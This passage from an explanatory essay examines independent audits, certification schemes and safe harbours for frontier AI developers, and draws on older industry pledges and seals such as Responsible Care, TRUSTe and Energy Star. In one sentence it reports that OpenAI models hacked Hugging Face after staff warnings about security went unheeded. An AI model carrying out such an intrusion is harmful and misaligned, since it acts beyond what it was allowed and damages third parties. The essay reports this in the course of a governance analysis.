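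Her remedies are minimum qualifications, defined criteria, published methods, disclosure of business relationships before the work begins, and independent review of the quality of auditors' work. She also wants auditors to have enough evidence and the freedom to report unfavourable findings. That freedom matters most when a developer disputes a finding or tries to narrow the audit's scope after the auditor discovers something serious.

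In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, makes the broader criticism that the accord leaves the companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Strict rules on who may audit would not solve this, because even a fully independent auditor examines only what the contract covers.

### A favourable report with a narrow scope

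Suppose Larkfield makes the same promises as the six signatories and hires Northgate, an invented audit firm. The contract covers 12 of Larkfield's 40 safety controls, all on its customer chatbot. It leaves out the experimental agents that Larkfield's engineers run in test environments.

Northgate tests the 12 controls competently and finds that 11 of them, or 92%, operate as intended. Larkfield announces that "an independent audit has confirmed the effectiveness of our safety controls". Northgate has confirmed only 11 of the 40 controls, or 27.5%, and has no evidence about the 28 outside its contract. Larkfield has 39 working controls if all 28 work and 25 if half of them fail, but Northgate's report would be the same in either case.

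The omission is also likely to mislead customers. Many of the incidents that preceded the accord began in test environments, so a customer who had read about the incidents would probably assume that an audit of "safety controls" covered those environments.

Now suppose that Northgate designed the chatbot's controls a year earlier for $2 million, while its audit fee is $300,000. An unfavourable report would criticise Northgate's own work, and Northgate could lose the next consulting contract. It may still report honestly, but readers can't allow for the conflict of interest if nobody tells them about the earlier contract. Desai gives both the narrow scope and the auditor's role in designing the controls as reasons to scrutinise a favourable report.

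The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* names the danger in its title. Audit-washing resembles gloss-over disclosure but is more persuasive, because the company can cite an outsider's true findings instead of its own.

A narrow scope can be reasonable. Northgate might learn far more from spending three months on 12 controls than on all 40, and Larkfield could commission an audit of the rest later. Larkfield could also fairly say that it had hired an external auditor. It is less clear that it had kept the whole promise, since the accord refers to "the controls", which a strict reader would take to mean all 40.

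Most of the harm would disappear if the announcement had to begin with the scope: "Northgate examined 12 of our 40 controls. It did not examine agents in test environments. It designed the controls that it examined." Few marketing departments would choose to write this, so a rule or an auditor's contract would have to require it.

### The critics' own interest, and the case for the accord

The auditors who want stricter rules would profit from them. Schellman sells accredited AI audits, as the note above Desai's article discloses. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) similarly calls for rules, arguing that a credible market protects the public and keeps careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. The piece is apparently by Patrick Sullivan, a vice-president at A-LIGN. A-LIGN's *Patrick Sullivan* lists SOC 2 and ISO 27001, two widely used checks on data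 security, among the firm's services.

Their interest is a reason to judge each proposal separately, though it doesn't make them wrong. Requirements for accreditation and professional qualifications would favour established firms over a small non-profit or a university laboratory, even if the newcomers understood the models better. A duty to disclose conflicts and exclusions would burden the established firms too, so their support for it is more persuasive. Desai acknowledges that an expensive process could shut out smaller developers. Wheeler, who had no audit business to promote, was similarly critical of the accord.

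Londoño (2026) gives the most favourable assessment of the accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. He considers it in many ways a positive step and a path towards a self-regulatory standard, but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. He also criticised the government's unpublished tests, so his support does not extend to everything the White House does.

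A supporter could add that nobody yet knows the best way to audit a frontier model. If Congress set auditors' qualifications now, it might choose those of accountants and exclude the researchers who discover most of the dangerous behaviour. Letting six companies try different auditors could show which methods work, but outsiders would need to be able to compare the results. If the companies keep their reports private, only they and the auditors they pay will learn from them.

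### Why a developer may prefer the lenient auditor

Any system that lets developers choose their auditors has to deal with competition between those auditors. In a normal market, competition rewards the firm that does the best work for the price. But developers who pay for an audit may judge the work differently from the people who later rely on it.

Suppose a strict auditor fails 30% of models and a lenient one fails 5%. A failure delays the launch and costs the developer $20 million. The expected cost is then $6 million with the strict auditor (0.30 × $20 million) and $1 million with the lenient one. If Larkfield's model is typical, Larkfield can expect to save $5 million by choosing the lenient auditor, even if both charge the same fee.

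Larkfield would still choose the strict auditor if that auditor's report brought in at least $5 million more profit from customers. But customers would have to know which auditor is stricter, and the accord does nothing to help them find out. The strict auditor may eventually lower its standards to keep its clients, without anyone deciding to deceive the public.

Lawmakers and researchers have proposed several ways to govern private auditors. None removes this pressure completely, but they deal with it in different ways.

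### Licensed private regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposed that governments license private regulators. To get a licence, a firm would have to show that its methods can achieve the outcomes the government has chosen. AI companies would have to buy supervision from a licensed firm of their choice. The government would supervise the private regulators and could withdraw their licences.

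The proposal is meant to solve two problems. Governments struggle to hire enough experts and to change their rules quickly, while companies that regulate themselves answer to nobody. A private regulator could pay for expertise and improve its tests every month, and the government would only need to judge whether those tests produced the required results.

A private regulator that is too lenient can lose its licence. Suppose leniency attracts clients worth an extra $10 million a year, and losing the licence would cost the regulator $60 million in future profits. Leniency then pays unless the regulator's chance of losing its licence in a given year is greater than one in six.

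The government can't reach that figure by waiting for disasters. If a lenient regulator's clients had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, the regulator would probably operate for decades before anyone noticed its leniency. This is the main weakness of judging private regulators by outcomes. The method works well for frequent, countable harms, such as minor collisions involving self-driving cars, but poorly for the rare, severe risks that frontier developers promise to prevent.

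Rechecking finished audits works better. Suppose the lenient firm examines 16 models a year and fails 5% of them, where the strict auditor would fail 30%. By the strict auditor's standard, the lenient firm wrongly passes about four models. If the government randomly rechecks one audit in ten, the chance of picking at least one of those four is about 34% (1 − 0.9⁴), or about double the required one in six. This assumes that the government's experts would recognise the mistake and that officials would then withdraw the licence. The government would still need some of the expertise it hoped to leave to the market, though perhaps only a tenth as much.

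How governments pay private regulators also matters. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) examines this using evolutionary game theory, which models how more profitable strategies spread through a population. The paper warns against rewarding private regulators only for catching unsafe companies, because companies would learn to adjust their behaviour to the regulators' efforts, leaving the regulators with little reason to develop better tests. It recommends that governments pay private regulators unless governments find that a regulator missed unsafe behaviour it should have detected. Random rechecks would provide the evidence for withholding payment. The result comes from a model rather than from real certifiers, but it shows that a licence with badly chosen rewards could fail even if everyone followed the rules.

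### Certificates with a safe harbour

California's Senate Bill 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have applied part of this idea by offering a reward instead of imposing an obligation. Under the 2025 version, the state's attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI developers or their models. Each body would have had to submit a plan for assessing risks and show that it was sufficiently independent of the AI industry. Certification would have been voluntary for developers.

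Certification would have given a developer a safe harbour, meaning some protection if someone sued it over an injury or damaged property. The bill did not become law in 2025. Fathom, the non-profit that promoted it, has since promoted similar bodies under the name "independent verification organisations".

A safe harbour gives developers a strong reason to volunteer for an audit, which the accord does not. It also makes a lenient certificate more valuable. Suppose that Larkfield faces a 2% chance each year of a $500 million judgment, an expected cost of $10 million. If a certificate halves that expected cost, it is worth $5 million a year, whether it comes from the most lenient approved body or the strictest. An injured person, who had no say in choosing the certifier, would bear part of the cost of a weak audit.

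The attorney general could have withdrawn approval from a body that lost its independence or whose certified model caused significant harm. The independence rule could have worked before anyone was hurt, if the attorney general's staff looked for problems. The harm rule would have come too late for the first victims, and because catastrophes are rare, they would seldom have triggered it, as with Hadfield and Clark's outcomes.

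The strength of the protection would also make a large difference. A complete defence ends the lawsuit once the company produces its certificate. A rebuttable presumption lets the injured person win by proving that the company was careless despite its certificate. With a presumption, a court could examine the audit's scope and notice that Larkfield had excluded its agents. Legislators could go further and protect a company only for risks that the certifier tested, which would give Larkfield a reason to ask Northgate for a wider audit.

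They could also make the certifier liable for part of the damage if its work was careless. A lenient certifier would then pay for its mistakes, but small firms might go bankrupt after one large claim, and good ones might refuse to examine the riskiest models.

### Assurance levels

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, sets out four numbered levels of assurance, which show customers how thorough an audit was. A customer who reads only that a company "passed an independent audit" can't tell whether the auditor spent two weeks reading documents or six months inside the company.

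At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the second, they see more private information, rely less on the company's word and look more at the organisation as a whole. Brundage and colleagues treat the lowest level as a starting point for frontier developers in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The two higher levels, which are not yet achievable, are meant to provide continuous checks.

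Events at OpenAI suggest why auditors' access matters. According to Duball's summary, *The New York Times* reported on the day of the accord, based on company emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before the models hacked Hugging Face. An auditor would probably have missed these warnings by seeing only the official policies and test results, but might have found them with the right to interview staff and read internal messages.

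Under the accord, all six companies could keep their promise with audits at the lowest level. If they had to disclose the level, a company could no longer present a light audit as equal to a deep one, and customers could reward companies that chose deeper audits. That would reduce the $5 million advantage of leniency in the earlier example.

Audit levels wouldn't eliminate lax auditing, because a level describes how much access the auditor gets and how thorough the audit is supposed to be. Two firms could both sell second-level audits, and one could still overlook awkward emails or accept poor explanations. Someone has to check that the auditor did the work the level requires. Brundage and colleagues therefore also want auditors to disclose financial ties and observe cooling-off periods before moving between roles, and want companies to use standard contract terms that make it harder to shop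 around for a favourable auditor. They also suggest exploring other ways to pay for audits.

One such way would be a common fund that developers pay into according to their size, with an independent body assigning an auditor to each company. The auditor would no longer need to please Larkfield to get hired again, and Larkfield couldn't save money by searching for the most lenient firm. That body would become very powerful, so it would need its own protection from the companies' influence. Levels and random assignment fit together well, since levels show readers how deeply an auditor looked and random assignment reduces the auditor's incentive to overlook problems.

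### Anthropic's draft bill

The question of who may audit has also reached Congress. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating among legislators. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the draft would not have required evaluators to have a licence, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

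There are reasonable arguments against a licence. Very few people can competently test a frontier model, and many of them work for small non-profits that might struggle with the fees and paperwork. A slow licensing office could leave a new model without an approved evaluator for months. The office might also come under the influence of the largest audit firms, which would benefit from keeping newcomers out.

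But if evaluators don't need a licence, the government can't remove a lenient one from the market. It would have to rely on the evaluator's reputation or on the government's power over the developer. The leaked draft limited that power by letting the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If a lenient evaluator had found nothing wrong, officials would have had to build much of that case themselves, possibly within a few weeks of a launch.

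A lighter rule could keep most of the benefits of an open market. Congress could let anyone evaluate models after registering, disclosing their clients and conflicts, and agreeing to random rechecks. It could then bar evaluators that repeatedly missed serious problems. A three-person laboratory could start work at once, and a firm that sold easy passes would risk losing its business.

The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Depending on the wording, this could have stopped a state from setting up its own licensing scheme, even though the federal bill contained none. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. The criticism about licences is harder to answer by redrafting a clause, because Anthropic would have to decide whether anyone besides the developer should have a say in who is fit to examine the developer's models.

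## What happened to older labels and pledges outside AI

AI labels and certificates are too new for anyone to know whether they change what companies do. ISO/IEC 42001 dates from the end of 2023 and AIUC-1 from 2025, and the signatories of the White House accord have until 31 December 2026 to hire their auditors. To judge a label or certificate, researchers need years of data on how companies behaved with and without it. Chemical makers, websites and appliance manufacturers have had pledges and seals for decades, and researchers have measured the results in several cases.

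### Responsible Care: a pledge without penalties

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish one company from another. The industry's main US trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of ten principles and six codes that every member had to adopt.

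The codes prescribed activities but let each company decide what results to aim for. One required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying how much, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress once a year, and the association required no outside verification. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had never expelled a company for falling short.

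King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members reduced their pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used the toxic emissions that 3,606 American factories reported to the government from 1987 to 1996. The factories belonged to about 1,500 companies, of which between 130 and 160 were members. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each factory's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, and scored it on how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

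The companies that joined polluted more than others of their size and type, and after joining they improved more slowly than non-members. This second finding is less certain because it lost statistical significance once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but none of their tests showed that the programme had helped.

Many members could truthfully have advertised a large improvement, because toxic emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period. Only a comparison with non-members showed that the pledge did not explain the improvement. The trade association, the American Chemistry Council, still publishes figures without this comparison. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. Readers can't tell how much of that cut is due to the programme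 without the figure for other companies.

In 2005 the association made certification by an outside body mandatory. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) examined 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. A 2013 draft of the paper had found that members began to pollute less than non-members after the change, and later work cited the draft as evidence that monitoring had fixed the programme. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) examined 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents.

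A likely reason is that an auditor who checks activities can confirm that a plant runs a waste-reduction programme even if its waste is not falling. ISO/IEC 42001 certification has the same limitation when customers treat it as a finding about a model.

### The UN Global Compact

The United Nations launched its Global Compact in 2000 as a pledge for companies in any industry. It now has ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. A company joins by having its chief executive sign a letter of support. It then reports on its progress every year, but the UN does not verify the reports. In the early years, a company could go four years without filing a report before the UN removed it from the list.

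The design and the reports closely resemble those of the OECD's brand for the Hiroshima code. A survey of 40 large members in 2008 found that they wrote more about commitments and management systems than about performance.

The Compact's founders defended the lack of enforcement because they wanted companies with serious problems to join, learn from better ones and gradually adopt their norms. Berliner and Prakash (2014), in *"Bluewashing" the Firm?*, tested this on 2,950 listed US companies from 2000 to 2010, of which 42 were members. "Bluewashing" refers to companies using their association with the UN, whose flag is blue, to improve their image.

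The researchers used ratings by analysts who record each company's "strengths" and "concerns". Most strengths are cheap to acquire, such as a recycling programme or a human rights policy. Concerns include hazardous waste, heavy emissions and major labour controversies, which cost much more to fix. The researchers measured how each member's ratings changed after it joined and subtracted the change at non-members over the same years. This removes both shared trends and any lasting difference between the two groups.

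Members adopted more policies while their records got worse. Their strengths rose by 1.45 standard deviations more than those of non-members, but their concerns also rose, by 0.71. A standard deviation measures how widely the companies' scores are spread.

With only 42 members, a few bad years at large companies could greatly affect the result. Analysts might also look harder at companies that have made a public pledge, though Berliner and Prakash found no sign that members' concerns attracted extra scrutiny. Or companies may join when they expect trouble, which would have come whether or not they joined. The result held when the researchers compared each member with five non-members of similar size and profit, but such matching cannot account for what managers expected. The study is strong evidence that membership was a poor sign of good conduct, but weaker evidence that membership made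 conduct worse.

The UN has since shortened the reporting deadlines and expelled more companies for missing them. Berliner and Prakash welcomed this but could not yet tell whether it had reduced shirking. The change punishes companies that don't report, but the members in the study had mostly reported and still not improved.

### TRUSTe's privacy seals

TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites, including Microsoft's and eBay's. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared sites with the seal to sites without it, using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software gave each site a new email address and counted the junk mail sent to it. It also installed each site's downloads on a separate virtual computer to look for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

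| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

A visitor who saw a TRUSTe seal should therefore have trusted the site a little less. The difference remained when Edelman looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail. BBBOnLine, a competing scheme, examined applicants in more detail. Its figure looks better, but the sample contained only three bad sites, so the advantage was not statistically significant. Its checks were slow, and it eventually closed the programme to new applicants.

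TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every certified site had to change something first. Both could be true even if the applicants were worse than average to begin with. TRUSTe had a better argument, which was that its rules covered different things from SiteAdvisor's tests. A site could follow its privacy policy perfectly and still send hundreds of emails a week, though few visitors would have known that the seal allowed this.

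In November 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had also skipped more than 1,000 annual reviews of certified sites between 2006 and January 2013, while telling the public on its website that it recertified every site each year. TRUSTe's chief executive regretted not living up to "our own standards" but described the problems as isolated and said the company had done most of its reviews, according to Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014).

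TRUSTe paid $200,000, or less than $200 per missed review, at a time when a seal could cost a website thousands of dollars a year. The order the FTC (2015) finalized the following March was a stronger deterrent, because it banned TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process and each violation could bring a penalty of up to $16,000. If each missed review counted as a separate violation, another 1,000 could have cost TRUSTe $16 million.

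It is hard to say whether the seals improved, because nobody seems to have repeated Edelman's comparison. TRUSTe paid New York another $100,000 in 2017 for failing to investigate properly whether outside companies were tracking children on clients' websites. MediaPost's *TRUSTe Settles Probe Over Children's Privacy Certifications* reports that the company said this conduct predated the federal order, so the case doesn't show that the order failed.

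The New York case is a warning for anyone designing a safe harbour for AI. TRUSTe ran an approved safe-harbour programme under the federal children's privacy law. When New York accused four companies of letting outsiders track children, three paid a total of $835,000. The fourth, Hasbro, took part in TRUSTe's programme and paid no fine, although the state later found fault with TRUSTe's checks.

### Why weak companies gain most from a cheap seal

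Edelman found what economists call adverse selection. When the people running a scheme can't tell good applicants from bad ones, the bad ones may have more reason to apply. Suppose two online shops each have 100,000 visitors a year and earn $1 from every visitor who trusts them.

1. Without a seal, 90% of visitors trust the strong shop and 60% trust the weak one, because the strong shop has a better reputation.
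2. A seal costs $8,000 a year and involves almost no checking. Visitors don't know this, and 92% of them trust any shop that displays it.
3. The strong shop would gain 2,000 trusting visitors, worth $2,000. After the fee it would lose $6,000, so it doesn't apply.
4. The weak shop gains 32,000 trusting visitors, worth $32,000. It buys the seal and makes $24,000.

The scheme has now certified only the weak shop, without anyone having taken a bribe or broken a rule.

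A strict seal can reverse this. Suppose the certifier requires real security, which the strong shop already has and the weak shop would have to spend $40,000 to install. Visitors learn that the seal is strict, and 99% trust a shop that has it. The strong shop would gain $9,000 from the seal, which costs $8,000, so it applies. The weak shop would gain $39,000 but spend $48,000 on the security and the seal, so it doesn't apply. If the security cost only $20,000, the weak shop would install it and deserve the seal.

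Edelman expresses the general condition in terms of probability. A seal is good news only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

In his data, about 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy sites, so untrustworthy sites were more than twice as likely to have it.

Edelman suggests that visitors are slow to notice and ignore a worthless seal, and that a scheme's respectable early members lend their reputation to later ones. In January 1998 TRUSTe had 28 certified sites, none of them untrustworthy. By January 2006 it had 1,554, of which 3.4% were untrustworthy. The trend is approximate because he had to judge the early members by how they behaved years later. If AI seals follow the same path, a scheme's good first members will be a poor guide to its membership five years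 later.

Responsible Care attracted dirtier companies for a similar reason. King and Lenox suggest that membership worked like insurance, because after an accident a company could cite its membership as proof that it had followed accepted practice. The companies most likely to have an accident valued this protection most.

### Energy Star's gas-powered alarm clock

The US government's Energy Star label identifies appliances that use less energy. In 2009 and 2010 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tried to get the label for products that didn't exist. Its investigators created four fake manufacturers, with websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones, and submitted 20 invented products (GAO, *Energy Star Program*, 2010).

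Energy Star approved 15 of the fake products. One was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. An automated system accepted its energy figures, so probably nobody read about it. Another was an air cleaner whose photograph showed a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached. A computer monitor was approved in 30 minutes. Real businesses then saw two of the fake companies on the government's list and contacted them to place orders.

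Energy Star rejected only two products, a light bulb and a ventilating fan, and never responded about three others. Both rejected products belonged to categories that required independent verification. This check worked for the fan because officials contacted the testing organisation named in GAO's application and learned that it had never tested such a fan. The air cleaner also needed confirmation from an outside laboratory, but officials accepted an email from the fake manufacturer instead.

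The government responded quickly. From 1 January 2011, products needed third-party certification to carry the Energy Star label, according to a later GAO report. Certifiers must retest at least 10% of certified models, and Energy Star publishes the names of products it disqualifies.

Energy Star products are now tested in much greater numbers. By the time of Energy Star's *Integrity Report 2007*, the Environmental Protection Agency had tested 172 models in the programme's entire history, and a year later more than 40,000 models carried the label. In 2023 alone, certifiers tested 1,218 models and 94% complied, according to Energy Star's *Verification Testing Rates* (2024). The roughly 73 failures are somewhat reassuring, because a scheme that never finds any is probably not checking properly.

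The 94% figure covers a single year, so it doesn't prove that appliances improved after the reform. The best evidence of improvement concerns compact fluorescent bulbs. In 2013 Energy Star began to require extra tests and better quality control from brands whose bulbs came from certain suppliers, and it reports that the disqualification rate for these bulbs then fell meaningfully. This is the programme's own account, but its managers would have had little reason to publish lists of failures if they had only wanted to look good.

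### Why silence is not always bad news

A seal is a claim that a company chooses to make, but in a simple market, companies would not benefit from staying silent. Suppose five AI developers test their models for safety and score 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Customers know that all five have results. If no developer publishes its score, customers assume that each model scored the average, 60.

The developers that score 80 and 100 will publish, because they are better than customers think. The three that stay silent average 40, so the developer with 60 publishes too. The remaining two average 30, so the developer with 40 publishes as well. Customers can then work out that the last silent company has the 20, so all five scores become known without a law requiring disclosure.

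If the market also includes five developers who never ran the test, customers can't tell them apart from developers who are hiding a result. These five developers' models also average 60. The developers with 80 and 100 publish as before. The eight silent developers average 52.5, so the one with 60 publishes too. The remaining seven average (20 + 40 + 5 × 60) / 7, or about 51. The developers with 20 and 40 now do better by keeping quiet, because customers assume their scores are about 51.

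The second market is much closer to the actual AI market. Outsiders seldom know which tests a developer has run, and a company may have security reasons for withholding a result. Some companies also keep quiet about good work, which Kim and Lyon call "undue modesty" in *Greenwash vs. Brownwash*, a paper that tries to explain both this and exaggeration. A company with a bad result can hide among the others more easily when there are many innocent reasons for silence. Requiring every developer to run a given test, or at least to disclose whether it did, would remove much of this cover even if publishing the scores stayed voluntary.

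### When the threat of exposure makes companies say less

Watchdogs usually attack misleading claims, which can make companies quieter as well as more honest. Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell modelled this in *Greenwash* (2011). In their model, a company can publish its environmental successes while hiding its failures, and an activist may investigate and punish it for doing so. More pressure from activists reduces this kind of greenwash but leads some companies to disclose less.

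Larkfield, an invented company, has one good safety result and one bad one. Publishing only the good result would bring in $4 million in extra business. Publishing both would cost it $1 million, and publishing neither would cost nothing. With no watchdog, Larkfield would publish only the good result.

Then a watchdog appears that has a 10% chance of discovering the bad result, and the scandal would cost Larkfield $60 million. That expected cost of $6 million turns the selective report's $4 million gain into a $2 million loss, so Larkfield does best to publish nothing. A rival with a milder bad result might still earn $1 million by publishing both results, so the same watchdog would push that company to disclose everything.

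Customers are probably better off with Larkfield's silence than with half the truth, but full disclosure would tell them more. Watchdogs who want full disclosure therefore have to criticise silence as well as half-truths, or lawmakers have to require companies to disclose, as California's SB 53 does for certain items in model reports.

Evidence from real companies is more encouraging about scrutiny. Christopher Marquis, Michael Toffel and Yanhua Zhou studied selective disclosure by companies in many countries, measuring it as the gap between the share of items a company reports and the share of harm those items represent. *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure* (Work in Progress, 2016) explains that the worst polluters are less likely to greenwash, because activists watch them more closely and are more likely to catch them. The effect was especially strong in countries with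 many environmental groups or with strong civil liberties and political rights.

If the same holds for AI, the best-known developers may be more careful about what they publish than middling companies that nobody watches. But the measure can't show whether scrutiny makes companies more open, because a company that reports nothing covers 0% of the items and 0% of the harm, which gives it the same gap of zero as a company that reports everything. So Marquis and colleagues' finding is compatible with Lyon and Maxwell's, and a watchdog that scores companies by this gap should also publish their total coverage.

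### Two schemes with signs of real improvement

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect each other's plants. Joseph Rees studied it in detail and concluded that it had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox point to several differences from Responsible Care. The institute had few members, and regulation limited the competition between them. Above all, it had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice gave the commission its assessment of a plant, and the commission then did its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown.

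Rees's evidence is a case study, so it can't show how safe the plants would have been without the institute. Researchers have used stricter, statistical tests on ISO 14001, an international standard for managing environmental effects. As with ISO/IEC 42001, outside auditors check and certify an organisation's routines. Berliner and Prakash summarise research that found American facilities complied better with the Clean Air Act if they adopted ISO 14001, and another study that found adopters cut their pollution. But they also cite a British study that found no improvement in compliance and an American one that found some evidence that the standard had no effect on environmental performance.

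ISO 14001 included outside audits, as did Responsible Care after 2005, so audits can't be enough on their own. The nuclear institute also had the backing of a regulator that could close a plant. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King similarly writes that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from outside groups or the threat of regulation, and need clear and impartial evaluation. The White House accord has no such regulator, and its six signatories compete fiercely.

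### Where the comparison with AI is weak

King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because American factories had to report their toxic emissions, whether or not they belonged to the programme. They warned that a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. AI is currently one of them, because no public record lists each developer's dangerous incidents in common units, year by year. Even with a complete list of signatories, researchers could not compare their incident records with those of other developers.

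Researchers could compare members of Responsible Care with more than 1,000 non-members. A similar comparison would be difficult for AI because only a handful of companies build frontier models, and most of the largest have signed at least one set of commitments. If they all became safer after signing, researchers would struggle to separate the effect of the pledge from that of better technology, new laws or public alarm.

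Appliances are easier to certify than AI systems because a refrigerator model normally stays the same after its test. Annual retests like Energy Star's would therefore protect AI customers much less than they protect refrigerator buyers.

The small number of frontier AI developers could also make them easier to check. TRUSTe's staff had to keep track of well over 1,000 websites, most of them obscure, but a few competent auditors could visit every frontier developer several times a year. Journalists and researchers already read these developers' reports line by line, which no one did for the average member of the Global Compact.

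The largest difference between the chemical industry's pledges and those of frontier AI developers is the kind of harm they cover. Pollution is continuous, so outsiders can tell from a company's emissions within a year or two whether it is keeping its promises. King and Lenox decided against judging chemical companies by their accidents because accidents were too rare to tell them much about any one company, and the catastrophes that frontier developers promise to prevent would be even rarer.
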